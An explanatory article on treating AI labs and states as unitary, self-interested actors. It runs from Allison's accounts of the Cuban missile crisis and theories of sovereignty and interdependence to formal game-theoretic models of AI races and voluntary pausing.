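# Modelling AI labs and states as unitary, self-interested actors

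## What it means to treat a lab or a state as one self-interested actor

In economics and the study of international relations, a unitary actor is an organisation or state that analysts model as one decision-maker with one consistent set of preferences. Economists have long treated the firm as a single profit-seeker, and diplomatic historians write "Moscow" or "Washington" for whole governments. Much writing on artificial intelligence (AI) does the same with states, above all the United States and China, and with labs, meaning companies, or units of companies, that develop advanced AI models. Formal race models, in which rivals choose how much safety to give up in order to develop AI first, rely on this simplification, as does everyday talk about who is ahead and who would break an agreement to slow down. It makes analysis much easier, but it can mislead, and the best-known study of how it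 misleads is about a naval blockade.

### One blockade, two accounts

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On one account, the United States then weighed its options and chose the best. Diplomacy would have given the Soviet Union time to finish the sites. An invasion would have sent American troops against about 20,000 Soviet soldiers. An air strike might have missed some of the missiles and would have killed Russians, risking Soviet retaliation in Berlin or Turkey. A blockade showed resolve, relied on American naval superiority in the Caribbean, and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, so the United States chose it. The political scientist Graham Allison gave a fuller version of this account in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), as an example of how most analysts explain foreign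 policy.

The other account explains the blockade as the course that several people and services could settle on, rather than as the choice of a single actor called the United States. Most of the advisers President John F. Kennedy gathered favoured an air strike at first. Kennedy wanted a small, precise one, but the Air Force had a plan for much heavier bombing and would not guarantee that the bombing would destroy every missile. The Navy already had ships nearby and a plan for a blockade. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, and Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, favoured the blockade, while Air Force general Curtis LeMay pressed for strikes. Republicans in Congress had meanwhile made Cuba an issue in the coming elections, so a purely diplomatic answer would have looked weak.

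Both accounts end with the same naval blockade of Cuba, but they support different guesses about what might have happened instead. If the United States is one actor, excluding Robert Kennedy and Sorensen from the discussions changes nothing, because the country's interests stay the same. But if the policy came out of an argument, the absence of two people who argued for it might have led to bombing. Disputes over AI raise the same issue with more participants, since firms that make chips, rent out data centres or train models bargain alongside ministries and agencies.

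### Unity, closedness and self-regard

The phrase "self-interested actor" combines three assumptions that are easier to judge separately. The first, unity, is that an actor's members and offices pursue one goal, or that an analyst can treat them as if they did. In the strict form that Allison describes, the nation has one set of goals (equivalent to a single utility function), one list of perceived alternatives, and one estimate of the consequences of each. The second, closedness, is that an actor's people, knowledge, money and machines lie inside a boundary that it controls. The third, self-regard, is that an actor cares only about its own payoff, whether absolute or relative to a rival's.

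Self-interest includes more than greed. Let *x* be a lab's own payoff and *y* its rival's. A lab that maximises *x* wants absolute gains. A lab that maximises *x* − *ry*, where *r* is a positive number, will give up some of its own gains to hold its rival back. Both labs are self-interested, as is a lab that slows down for fear of an accident that would ruin it. The assumption of self-interest fails only when a lab values the welfare of others for its own sake, for instance when it accepts a lower *x* to prevent harm that would fall entirely on strangers.

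Any of these assumptions can fail while the rest hold. In the Cuban case, it is mainly unity that fails. The services and the president's aides wanted different things, although nobody in the room was working for the Soviet Union's good and the ships and aircraft all belonged to the United States. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of writing on AI sovereignty (a state's ability to control the AI systems, data and computing resources on which it depends), gives an example in which only closedness fails. A government may keep full legal authority over a public service but have no practicable way to leave the cloud company that hosts it, because leaving would mean rewriting applications, moving large datasets and retraining staff. Such a government can still be completely united and selfish. Self-regard alone fails in a lab that has one undisputed owner and its own chips, if that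 owner would rather finish second than put the public at risk.

### Why analysts keep the simplification

By the middle of the twentieth century, the simplification had become the basis of a whole school of international relations. Nye (2025), in *Transnational and Transgovernmental Relations*, a 1970s essay reissued by Routledge, lists the assumptions of this "state-centric realism": the significant relations are those between states, states act as coherent units, and military and political security dominates their aims. Few realists believed that governments really had one mind, but they had reasons for thinking that the simplification did little harm.

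The most influential argument for treating a state as one self-interested actor came from Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, by which he means only that no authority above states can protect them. Each state must therefore look after its own security. States that do this badly suffer, and others copy those that do it well. Over time these pressures push states towards similar conduct, whatever their internal politics. Democracies and dictatorships alike arm themselves and ally against a power that grows too strong. An analyst can then make predictions from the number of great powers alone. Waltz argued, for example, that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with three or more. His theory covers broad patterns, and he held that explaining a particular government decision takes a different kind of theory.

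Thomas Schelling's argument about nuclear deterrence shows how useful the simplification can be, since it requires no knowledge of Soviet ministries. As Allison recounts, Schelling argued that equal arsenals alone do not make nuclear war less likely, because the risk depends on whether a first strike by either side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. If neither side can do this, an attack would be suicidal, and no rational opponent would choose it.

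Milton Friedman gave a more general justification for such assumptions in a 1953 essay on method in economics. He argued that a model should be judged by its predictions, so unrealistic premises don't count against it. In a passage that Evonomics reprints, he gives the example of an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that he measures the angles and solves the equations in his head. The player doesn't do this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow reach the same result. Friedman thought that firms similarly behave as if they maximised profit, because those that stray too far from doing so go out of business.

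Waltz and Friedman both rely on selection, which makes survivors alike only if poor performers suffer soon enough and often enough. That is plausible for corner shops, but less so for great powers, which rarely disappear, or for a handful of AI labs whose investors will carry them through years of losses. Labs may instead become alike partly through imitation, since they watch one another closely.

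Friedman's essay also gives less support than its fame suggests. Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that the essay is ambiguous and inconsistent, so readers can draw from it several different positions on what makes an assumption unrealistic and what predictive tests are for. An appeal to Friedman therefore settles little until the analyst specifies what the model is meant to predict. Treating a lab as one profit-seeker may be good enough to forecast that it will buy more chips, but too inaccurate to forecast whether its board will dismiss the chief executive.

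Realists also have a more testable reply. The textbook chapter *Realism* says that when a foreign ministry and a defence ministry express different views, the government steps in to produce one authoritative policy, and that officials or companies bypass the state unchecked only where the stakes are low. If this is right, states should look most like single actors on the issues that matter most to them, and AI is now such an issue for several governments.

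### Offices, factions and coalitions

Allison thought the Cuban missile crisis was an ideal case for the single-actor account, because a small group made the decision under threat of nuclear war. He compared the analyst to someone who sees chess moves appear on a screen without seeing who makes them. The viewer would naturally guess that one player is planning the moves to win, but a strange enough run of moves might suggest that several half-independent organisations each move their own pieces by routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move. If the players are bargaining, Black might lose a knight for nothing in return because one of them wanted the black rook to become the chief guardian of the king's side of the board.

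Allison's three accounts of the blockade follow these guesses. In the rational-actor account, a government's action is a choice, and the analyst explains it by finding the goal it served. In the organisational-process account, the action is the output of large organisations running routines they worked out beforehand, which leaders can disturb but cannot really control. In the bargaining account, it results from a contest among officials with unequal power and may be nobody's first preference.

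Routines matter most where they explain facts that a single purpose cannot easily explain. The Soviet Union tried to bring the missiles to Cuba in secret, yet its crews camouflaged the sites only after American planes had found them, and troops who were supposedly under cover decorated their barracks with Red Army stars visible from the air. A single actor trying to keep the missiles secret would have hidden the sites first, but Soviet departments that had never built a missile base abroad and were following their procedures from home might easily fail to. The realists can point out that once Kennedy had chosen the blockade, the armed services carried it out.

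Later critics have found problems in Allison's models. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined their internal logic and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviewed the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of Allison's paper, and judged that it fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the 1971 edition's conceptual problems unresolved. The bargaining account also needs evidence that outsiders seldom have. In 1971 Allison correctly guessed that Kennedy had made a private deal over American missiles in Turkey, as White House tapes later confirmed, but Soviet records showed that he was wrong about which officials had advised Khrushchev. Anyone who explains a lab's conduct by its factions risks similar mistakes, because labs don't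 usually publish the minutes of their meetings.

Richard Cyert and James March made the equivalent challenge for firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) explains that they replaced the single profit-seeker with a coalition of people who want different things, held together by side payments. Some of these payments are money, but many are policy commitments. Gibbons imagines a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields at the expense of others. The promise decides what kind of school there will be, as well as who gets what. In a lab, likewise, a pledge on safety research or the timing of product releases may be what keeps one group of staff or investors from leaving. The lab's goals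 then result from the bargain and can change when it does.

In such a coalition, units with relevant information also shade their reports to influence decisions, and the people who receive the reports learn to discount them. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time managing their own coalition than dealing with the outside world. Gibbons observes that most economic models of authority still leave all this out and assume that whatever the boss chooses happens. Robert Putnam applies a related idea to diplomacy in his two-level games, in which each leader bargains abroad and must also win approval at home.

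### Ties that bypass governments

Allison, Cyert and March divide the actor into parts but mostly still draw its boundary around one government or one firm. Nye and Keohane (1971) questioned that boundary in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*. They used "transnational relations" for contacts, coalitions and interactions across state borders that the central foreign-policy organs of governments do not control. The state-centric picture allows for citizens and companies influencing world politics by pressing their own government, but they can also bypass it and deal directly with foreign governments and societies.

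Oil companies, trade unions, churches, revolutionary movements and scientific networks all act across borders independently of governments, and officials sometimes do too. Nye and Keohane mention American military officers who sided with officers from allied countries against other parts of the US government, and European agriculture ministers who had come to share an outlook while each fought a finance minister at home. Such officials make it harder to distinguish a divided state from an open one. In their introduction, Nye and Keohane classified people by the position they held, because nobody can say exactly when an official stops acting for the government and starts acting independently.

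They thought that transnational organisations were still tied to particular countries. They cited figures showing that, in 150 multinational companies based in the United States in the 1960s, 21 per cent of employees but only 1.5 per cent of managers were non-American. A lab can recruit worldwide and still have its leadership, its legal home and most of its money in one country. Closedness is therefore a matter of degree, and a lab's management can be closed even if its staff is not.

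### The territorial trap and four kinds of sovereignty

In 1994 the geographer John Agnew named the thinking behind closed boundaries the "territorial trap". He argued that theorists fall into it when they take states to be fixed blocks of sovereign space, treat domestic and foreign affairs as separate realms, and assume that each state's borders contain a society. These assumptions may be roughly true in some periods and places, but the trap is to treat them as true by definition. Tran notes Milton Mueller's argument that territorial assumptions fit digital networks poorly. An AI model that engineers train in one country, on chips from another, and run in data centres in several more can't be placed within a single state's territory.

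If territory does not settle what a state controls, then "sovereignty" also needs to be split into separate meanings. Stephen Krasner distinguished four in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999). The table illustrates them with AI examples that are not Krasner's.

| Kind of sovereignty | What a state with it has | How a state might lack it in AI |
|---|---|---|
| International legal | Recognition by other states as an independent equal that can make treaties | Other governments will not sign an AI treaty with it, however many chips its firms make |
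| Westphalian | Freedom from any outside authority over how it governs its territory | A foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over data stored in the country |
| Domestic | Public authorities that can make their decisions stick at home | A regulator has strong legal powers and too few qualified staff to use them |
| Interdependence | Control over what crosses its borders, including goods, money, people and ideas | Officials cannot stop residents downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy |

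A state can have one kind and lack another. Taiwan runs its own affairs, but few governments recognise it. Members of the European Union are fully recognised but have agreed to let common institutions overrule them on many matters. The kinds also differ in whether they concern a right or an ability, so a recognised state may be unable to police its borders. The closedness that race models assume is mostly of the last kind in the table, and a government can lose much of it without losing its legal standing.

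### Weaponised interdependence

Keohane and Nye thought that dense ties between countries would tend to make coercion less effective, because each side would have something to lose. They accepted that the United States looked like the hub of many networks, but expected other hubs to matter and the imbalances to shrink. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman argued that the imbalances last and that states use them.

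They argue that newcomers to a network tend to connect to whichever point already has the most connections. A service becomes more useful as more people join it, and the firm at the centre learns most from the traffic. Networks therefore come to depend on a few hubs, even when nobody planned it, and users find the hubs hard to leave because leaving makes sense only if many others leave at the same time. Firms build these hubs for profit or efficiency, and the states that have authority over them then use them for political ends.

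Farrell and Newman distinguish two such uses. The first is surveillance, in which a state with access to a hub can read what passes through it. They call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The second is denial, or the "chokepoint effect", in which the state can cut an adversary off from the hub or penalise those who let the adversary use it. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the general condition as one in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. In 2018, for example, the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that reached foreign companies with no presence on American soil. France's finance minister protested that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The sanctions mattered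 because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States.

To control a hub, a state needs to have it on its territory and to have domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show why these institutions matter. The United States and its allies can, if they agree, both monitor the financial messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers and exclude others from it. The United States can monitor the internet without its allies' consent, but it lacks the institutions to demand that other states be cut off. Farrell and Newman's theory also has a limit that matters for AI supply, which is that nobody has a chokepoint over a commodity that many suppliers sell and that needs no shared infrastructure.

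This argument partly weakens and partly supports the single-actor picture. It weakens the assumption that a state is closed, since a state may depend on machines and data flows that another state can inspect or shut down. Tran applies the point to AI, where chips, energy, cloud services, models and data all cross borders. But a government that controls a hub can behave very much like the calculating state of realist theory. How far it can do so depends on its own laws and on firms that it must give orders to, which again raises the question of whether the state acts as one.

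### A test for particular cases

None of these arguments shows that the simplification always fails, and Allison called it fruitful for many purposes. Whether it works has to be decided for each event, by comparing what a single self-interested actor would have done with what happened. Where the two differ, the test is whether the model can explain the event with more players or different payoffs.

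A fair prediction has to come before the act and start from interests that someone could have listed in advance. Allison warned in 1971 that an imaginative analyst can construct a value-maximising account of anything a government does by observing the act and then crediting the government with whatever goal it served. When the assumption of self-regard fails, the natural repair is to change the payoffs, and when unity fails, it is to add players. A failure of closedness is harder to repair, because adding a cloud company or a foreign supplier as another player helps only if the analyst can say where one player stops and the next begins. Any repair should also imply something further that could turn out to be false, since otherwise it only redescribes the event.

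The exposed missile sites in Cuba are a convenient test of the single-actor model. A single Soviet actor that wanted surprise would have hidden the sites, but the crews left them in the open. Changing the actor's goal doesn't fix the model, because leaders who wanted the Americans to see the missiles would have had no reason to bring them in secretly. The evidence fits better if we replace the single actor with several departments that followed their home routines in Cuba. Such departments could have kept the shipments secret and still neglected to hide the sites, and we would expect similar lapses, such as the stars on the barracks.

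## Race models in which each lab or state is one player

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, models how much safety teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each team is one player, and the model works the same way whether a team is a company or a country. Later researchers kept the unitary player but changed almost everything else, including the payoffs, the timing and the cause of a disaster. Their models differ on whether rivals can slow down, so treating labs and states as unitary actors does not by itself predict a reckless race.

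### From teams to major powers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

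Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by *ε*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety.

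The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either team's capability, and 67 per cent whether each knows only its own or both. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to skimp on safety.

The model contains all three parts of the single-actor picture. Each team makes one choice of safety level (unity), has its own capability, which never passes to a rival (closedness), and cares about other teams' success only through enmity (self-regard). Armstrong and colleagues' policy advice depends heavily on unity. They suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge, and in the example above, a merger that turns three teams into two cuts the risk from 67 to 50 per cent. The risk falls this way only if the merged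 team acts as one. If its two halves keep competing for control of the project, the number of players may not have fallen.

Allan Dafoe's research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) left the nature of the players more open. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure AI progress separately for each "strategically relevant actor", meaning the main organisations and countries, and to study these actors' legal structures, their goals and how they choose leaders. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, the notice for a talk by Dafoe at a Stanford security centre, lists similar questions: who the relevant actors are, what they want, and how they can avoid an international arms race. Most of the later formal models assume who the actors are, and this change shows even in how Armstrong and colleagues' original model is cited. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a report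 by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organisation RAND, describes the teams in that model as countries choosing their safety precautions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat major powers as the players. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that sees a rival nearing a dangerous lead in AI can sabotage the rival's project, and because every state knows this, none attempts such a lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out possible steps of escalation, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

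That last step depends on both unity and closedness. A government can police itself only if it can restrain every lab under its authority, including labs that want to continue. The attacker also needs a target that belongs only to its rival, and a missile silo is more likely to meet that condition than a data centre with customers in thirty countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise a different difficulty, which would remain even if states were perfect units. Large, well-funded projects might become very hard to hack or sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

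### Pause or race

Artificial superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant work. Opponents of a moratorium on developing it often argue that each state gains by continuing whatever its rival does, so no agreement to stop would last. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine this argument using a game with five quantities, in which two states each choose once between pausing and racing. They assume that states are self-interested, by which they mainly mean that states want survival, prosperity and a good position in the international system.

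| Symbol | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| *Δ* | How far the leading state is ahead in capability | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
| *W* | The winner's advantage, which is also what the loser misses | 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| *C* | What uncontrolled superintelligence costs each state, in units of a safe win | Can be above 1 |
| *σ* | Uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it | Above 0 |
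| *s* | A state's safety level | 1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races |

If *s* is a state's own safety level and *s′* its rival's, its expected payoff is:

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

A state that wins safely gets 1. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − *W*, because a loser may still benefit from the technology. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*. Only the winner's precautions matter, since the game ends when one side succeeds.

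The chance of winning follows a logistic curve. When both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)), which is one half at parity. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of an extra lead of 0.15, which is the amount of safety it gives up. If *σ* is 0.1 and the states are otherwise evenly matched, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

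In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states, *W* = 1. If the rival pauses, a state's expected payoff is 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) from racing. The state therefore does better to pause too if *C*, the loss from catastrophe, is more than about 1.59 times the value of a safe win.

Pausing is much less attractive if the rival races. The pausing state then has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely and an 82 per cent chance that the rival wins after taking a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15*C*. If it races too, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*. With unrounded probabilities, the two payoffs are equal when *C* is about 8.86, so a self-interested state will pause beside a racing rival only if catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

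Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds", three of which appear at parity. When *C* is below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does, which they call Preemption. When *C* is above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. In the third world, Trust, *C* falls between these values and each state wants to do what the other does. Both prefer pausing together to racing together, but a state that expects its rival to race will race.

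The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap in capability. If *Δ* is 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy. When *C* is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing could ruin its victory. The laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a better chance of winning.

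Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*. The threshold beside a pausing rival is then *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1. Beside a racing rival it is *sW*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1. Roussel and colleagues draw their maps of the four worlds for three combinations of *W* and *σ*, and at parity the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause beside a pausing rival if *C* exceeds | Pause beside a racing rival if *C* exceeds |
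|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

If the rival pauses, doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold about as much as cutting the prize by 30 per cent. It lowers the threshold much further if the rival races, because it raises a pausing state's chance of winning from 18 to 32 per cent. The numbers also depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes this severe. But the same 15 per cent also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so anyone who uses the model with a higher risk from racing must also assume that racing is faster.

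### An official who counts half the cost

*C* is the cost to a state, but a person or a small group makes the decision. Suppose, in an example that is not from Roussel and colleagues' paper, that the official who decides counts the whole benefit of winning but only half the cost of a catastrophe, perhaps because the disaster would probably come after the next election. Both thresholds then double. At parity, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the country pauses only if the true cost is above about 3.18 when its rival pauses, or above about 17.73 when its rival races.

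For example, if the true cost to a country is 3, it should pause when its rival does, because pausing is worth 0.50 to the country as a whole and racing is worth about 0.33. But the official counts a cost of only 1.5, values racing at 0.51, and therefore races. A rival that has worked out the country's interests correctly but knows nothing about the official will wrongly expect a stable pause.

An analyst could still make the single-actor model fit the country's conduct by lowering *C* to 1.5, but the lower figure would suggest the wrong remedy. Better evidence about the danger might change the policy of a country that races because it expects a catastrophe to do limited harm. If the country instead races because the official will be gone before any catastrophe, the official may already have that evidence, and a longer term of office or a vote in the legislature might do more. A new official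 with a longer horizon should also change the policy even though the country's interests have not changed, which the single-actor model would not predict.

Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among the limitations of their model. These are the contests among people inside each nation that go on during the contest between nations. Their example is the United States, where the governing party competes to keep the presidency every four years and may therefore make short-term choices that conflict with the nation's long-term interest.

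The omission also affects their evidence that a moratorium is becoming more likely. They argue that states now perceive a higher cost of losing control (*C*), and point to expert open letters, polls, the declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This poll measures the American public's *C*, which affects the *C* in the model only to the extent that decision-makers share the public's view or fear its votes.

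### Firms that slow down for profit

If states can have selfish reasons to pause, companies might too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival labs soon supported the idea, and employees of the labs had already signed a statement on it in July. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms that want only profit can slow down without any government making them, so support for pacing does not necessarily mean that labs care about more than their own payoffs.

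In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is its speed added up over time. Safety knowledge advances independently at a constant speed *g*, below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once it passes that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk tends to grow with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together.

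Slowing down therefore protects a firm's own future income. Whether this is worth the lost growth depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which endless racing would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the real, changing risk. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which choices depend only on the current state of play. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and no such equilibrium keeps two level firms at the pace of safety research. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. Between the two values, both are equilibria.

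One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either pattern is possible. One firm starts with a small lead, exactly at the safety level. If it expects its rival to join it in pacing after catching up, slowing down is the better choice. If it expects the rival to go on racing, racing at once is better, worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival draws level. The same two firms with the same greed can therefore race or show restraint, depending on what they expect of each other. In the middle of the range between the cutoffs, both prefer the restrained outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

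Faster safety research makes pacing easier. At *g* = 0.9 the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up little growth. Faster research also makes racing less dangerous, which makes pacing harder, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's new model only when it is released, a time *L* after it is built, a cheating firm can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before rivals can respond. At middling levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. At high levels it survives any delay, and at low levels it fails however short the delay is. This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result, in which information about capabilities increases the danger. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can use what they learn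 about a rival only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms meet repeatedly and can use it to punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

A lab's call for restraint is therefore weak evidence against self-interest. Actual restraint by a trailing lab would be stronger evidence, since a firm that is behind always races until it catches up in the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct. A lab that gave up revenue to prevent a harm that left its own profits intact would also provide stronger evidence, since firms in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier still if firms took the rest of society's losses into account.

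They also treat each firm as a single actor, as Roussel and colleagues do with states, and the point about the official applies here too. Pacing becomes harder to sustain as firms become less patient. If a chief executive expects to leave in two years, or needs a new funding round by the spring, the firm may act less patiently than its long-term owners would like. An outsider would see a company racing for profit, even though the race is bad for most of the people who will receive the profit.

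### How the danger enters the payoff

Abraham and colleagues' RAND model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thought in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose steady or accelerated development, and exactly one reaches AGI first. The first country receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the steady country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

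If a country accelerates while its rival develops steadily, its expected reward rises by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by accelerating whatever the other does, but if both accelerate, both end up worse off than if neither had. If *c* is 3, they are in a coordination game, where it is stable for both to develop steadily and also for both to accelerate.

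Raising *c* further never removes the bad equilibrium. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the whole of *c*, even if the careful country wins, so it gains nothing by staying careful. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions. A state that pauses may win and so prevent the disaster, so it will pause even when its rival is racing if the disaster would be harmful enough. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on facts about the technology, such as whether a reckless project can do its damage without finishing first. Neither assumption concerns whether a state is a unitary actor.

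Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p* and countries meanwhile earn returns from ordinary progress. If each country commits to one policy for the whole game, steady development by both is stable when the steady return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*]. In the example with *c* = 1, the required margin is about 0.11 per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and 1 if it has a 50 per cent chance, so cooperation is easier when AGI seems further off.

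Much of the income from selling AI goes to companies, and a company may earn more by accelerating even where its country would earn less. Abraham and colleagues exclude this conflict from the RAND model by assuming that countries guide firms, and they do not consider firms' own tactics. They know that this is a simplification. Citing an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, among other work, they describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers with different incentives, and they leave a game with more players, including private firms, to future research.

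*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives each of two rival countries a security payoff equal to its own capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is positive. This has the same form as *x* − *ry*, the payoff of a lab that will give up some of its own gains to hold a rival back. Care over alignment, which here means keeping AI systems faithful to human intentions, slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses alone therefore always loses security, and both countries cut such care to the minimum.

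Catalini and colleagues present this as a prisoner's dilemma driven by rivalry, but each country would race even if *ψ* were zero, because its own capability always raises its payoff and the payoff leaves out catastrophe, the harm that makes the outcome regrettable. They defend this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. That may describe how some governments think, but a model built on it cannot show that restraint is ever in a country's interest.

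| Model | Players | What raises the risk of disaster | When a player gains by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | The winner's lack of precautions | When enmity is low, rivals are few or skill matters more than risk-taking |
| Abraham and colleagues, single round | Two countries | Acceleration by either | Beside a steady rival, if the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone |
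| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | The winner's lack of precautions | Above one cost beside a pausing rival, and above a higher one beside a racing rival at parity |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | How far the leader is ahead of safety research | When disaster threatens profits enough; at middling risk, if the rival will join in |
| Catalini and colleagues | Two economies | Absent from the payoff | Never |

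The models in the table all treat each player as unitary and self-interested, but their predictions range from certain racing to voluntary restraint. A forecast that two such players must race therefore needs further premises about the prize, the danger and what each side can observe. Waltz's and Friedman's defences of the single-actor simplification don't provide those premises.

### Two objections to the race frame

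Critics of the idea of an AI race often combine two independent claims. The first is that the United States and China are not in a race, because there is no finish line and no prize that only the winner can enjoy. The second is that neither country is a single racer, because each contains firms, agencies and researchers with different aims, many of whom work with people on the other side. Justin Sherman combined these claims in a 2019 essay for the think tank New America. He argued that the two countries' AI sectors are too entangled for one side's gain to be the other's loss, and that AI is many technologies rather than one.

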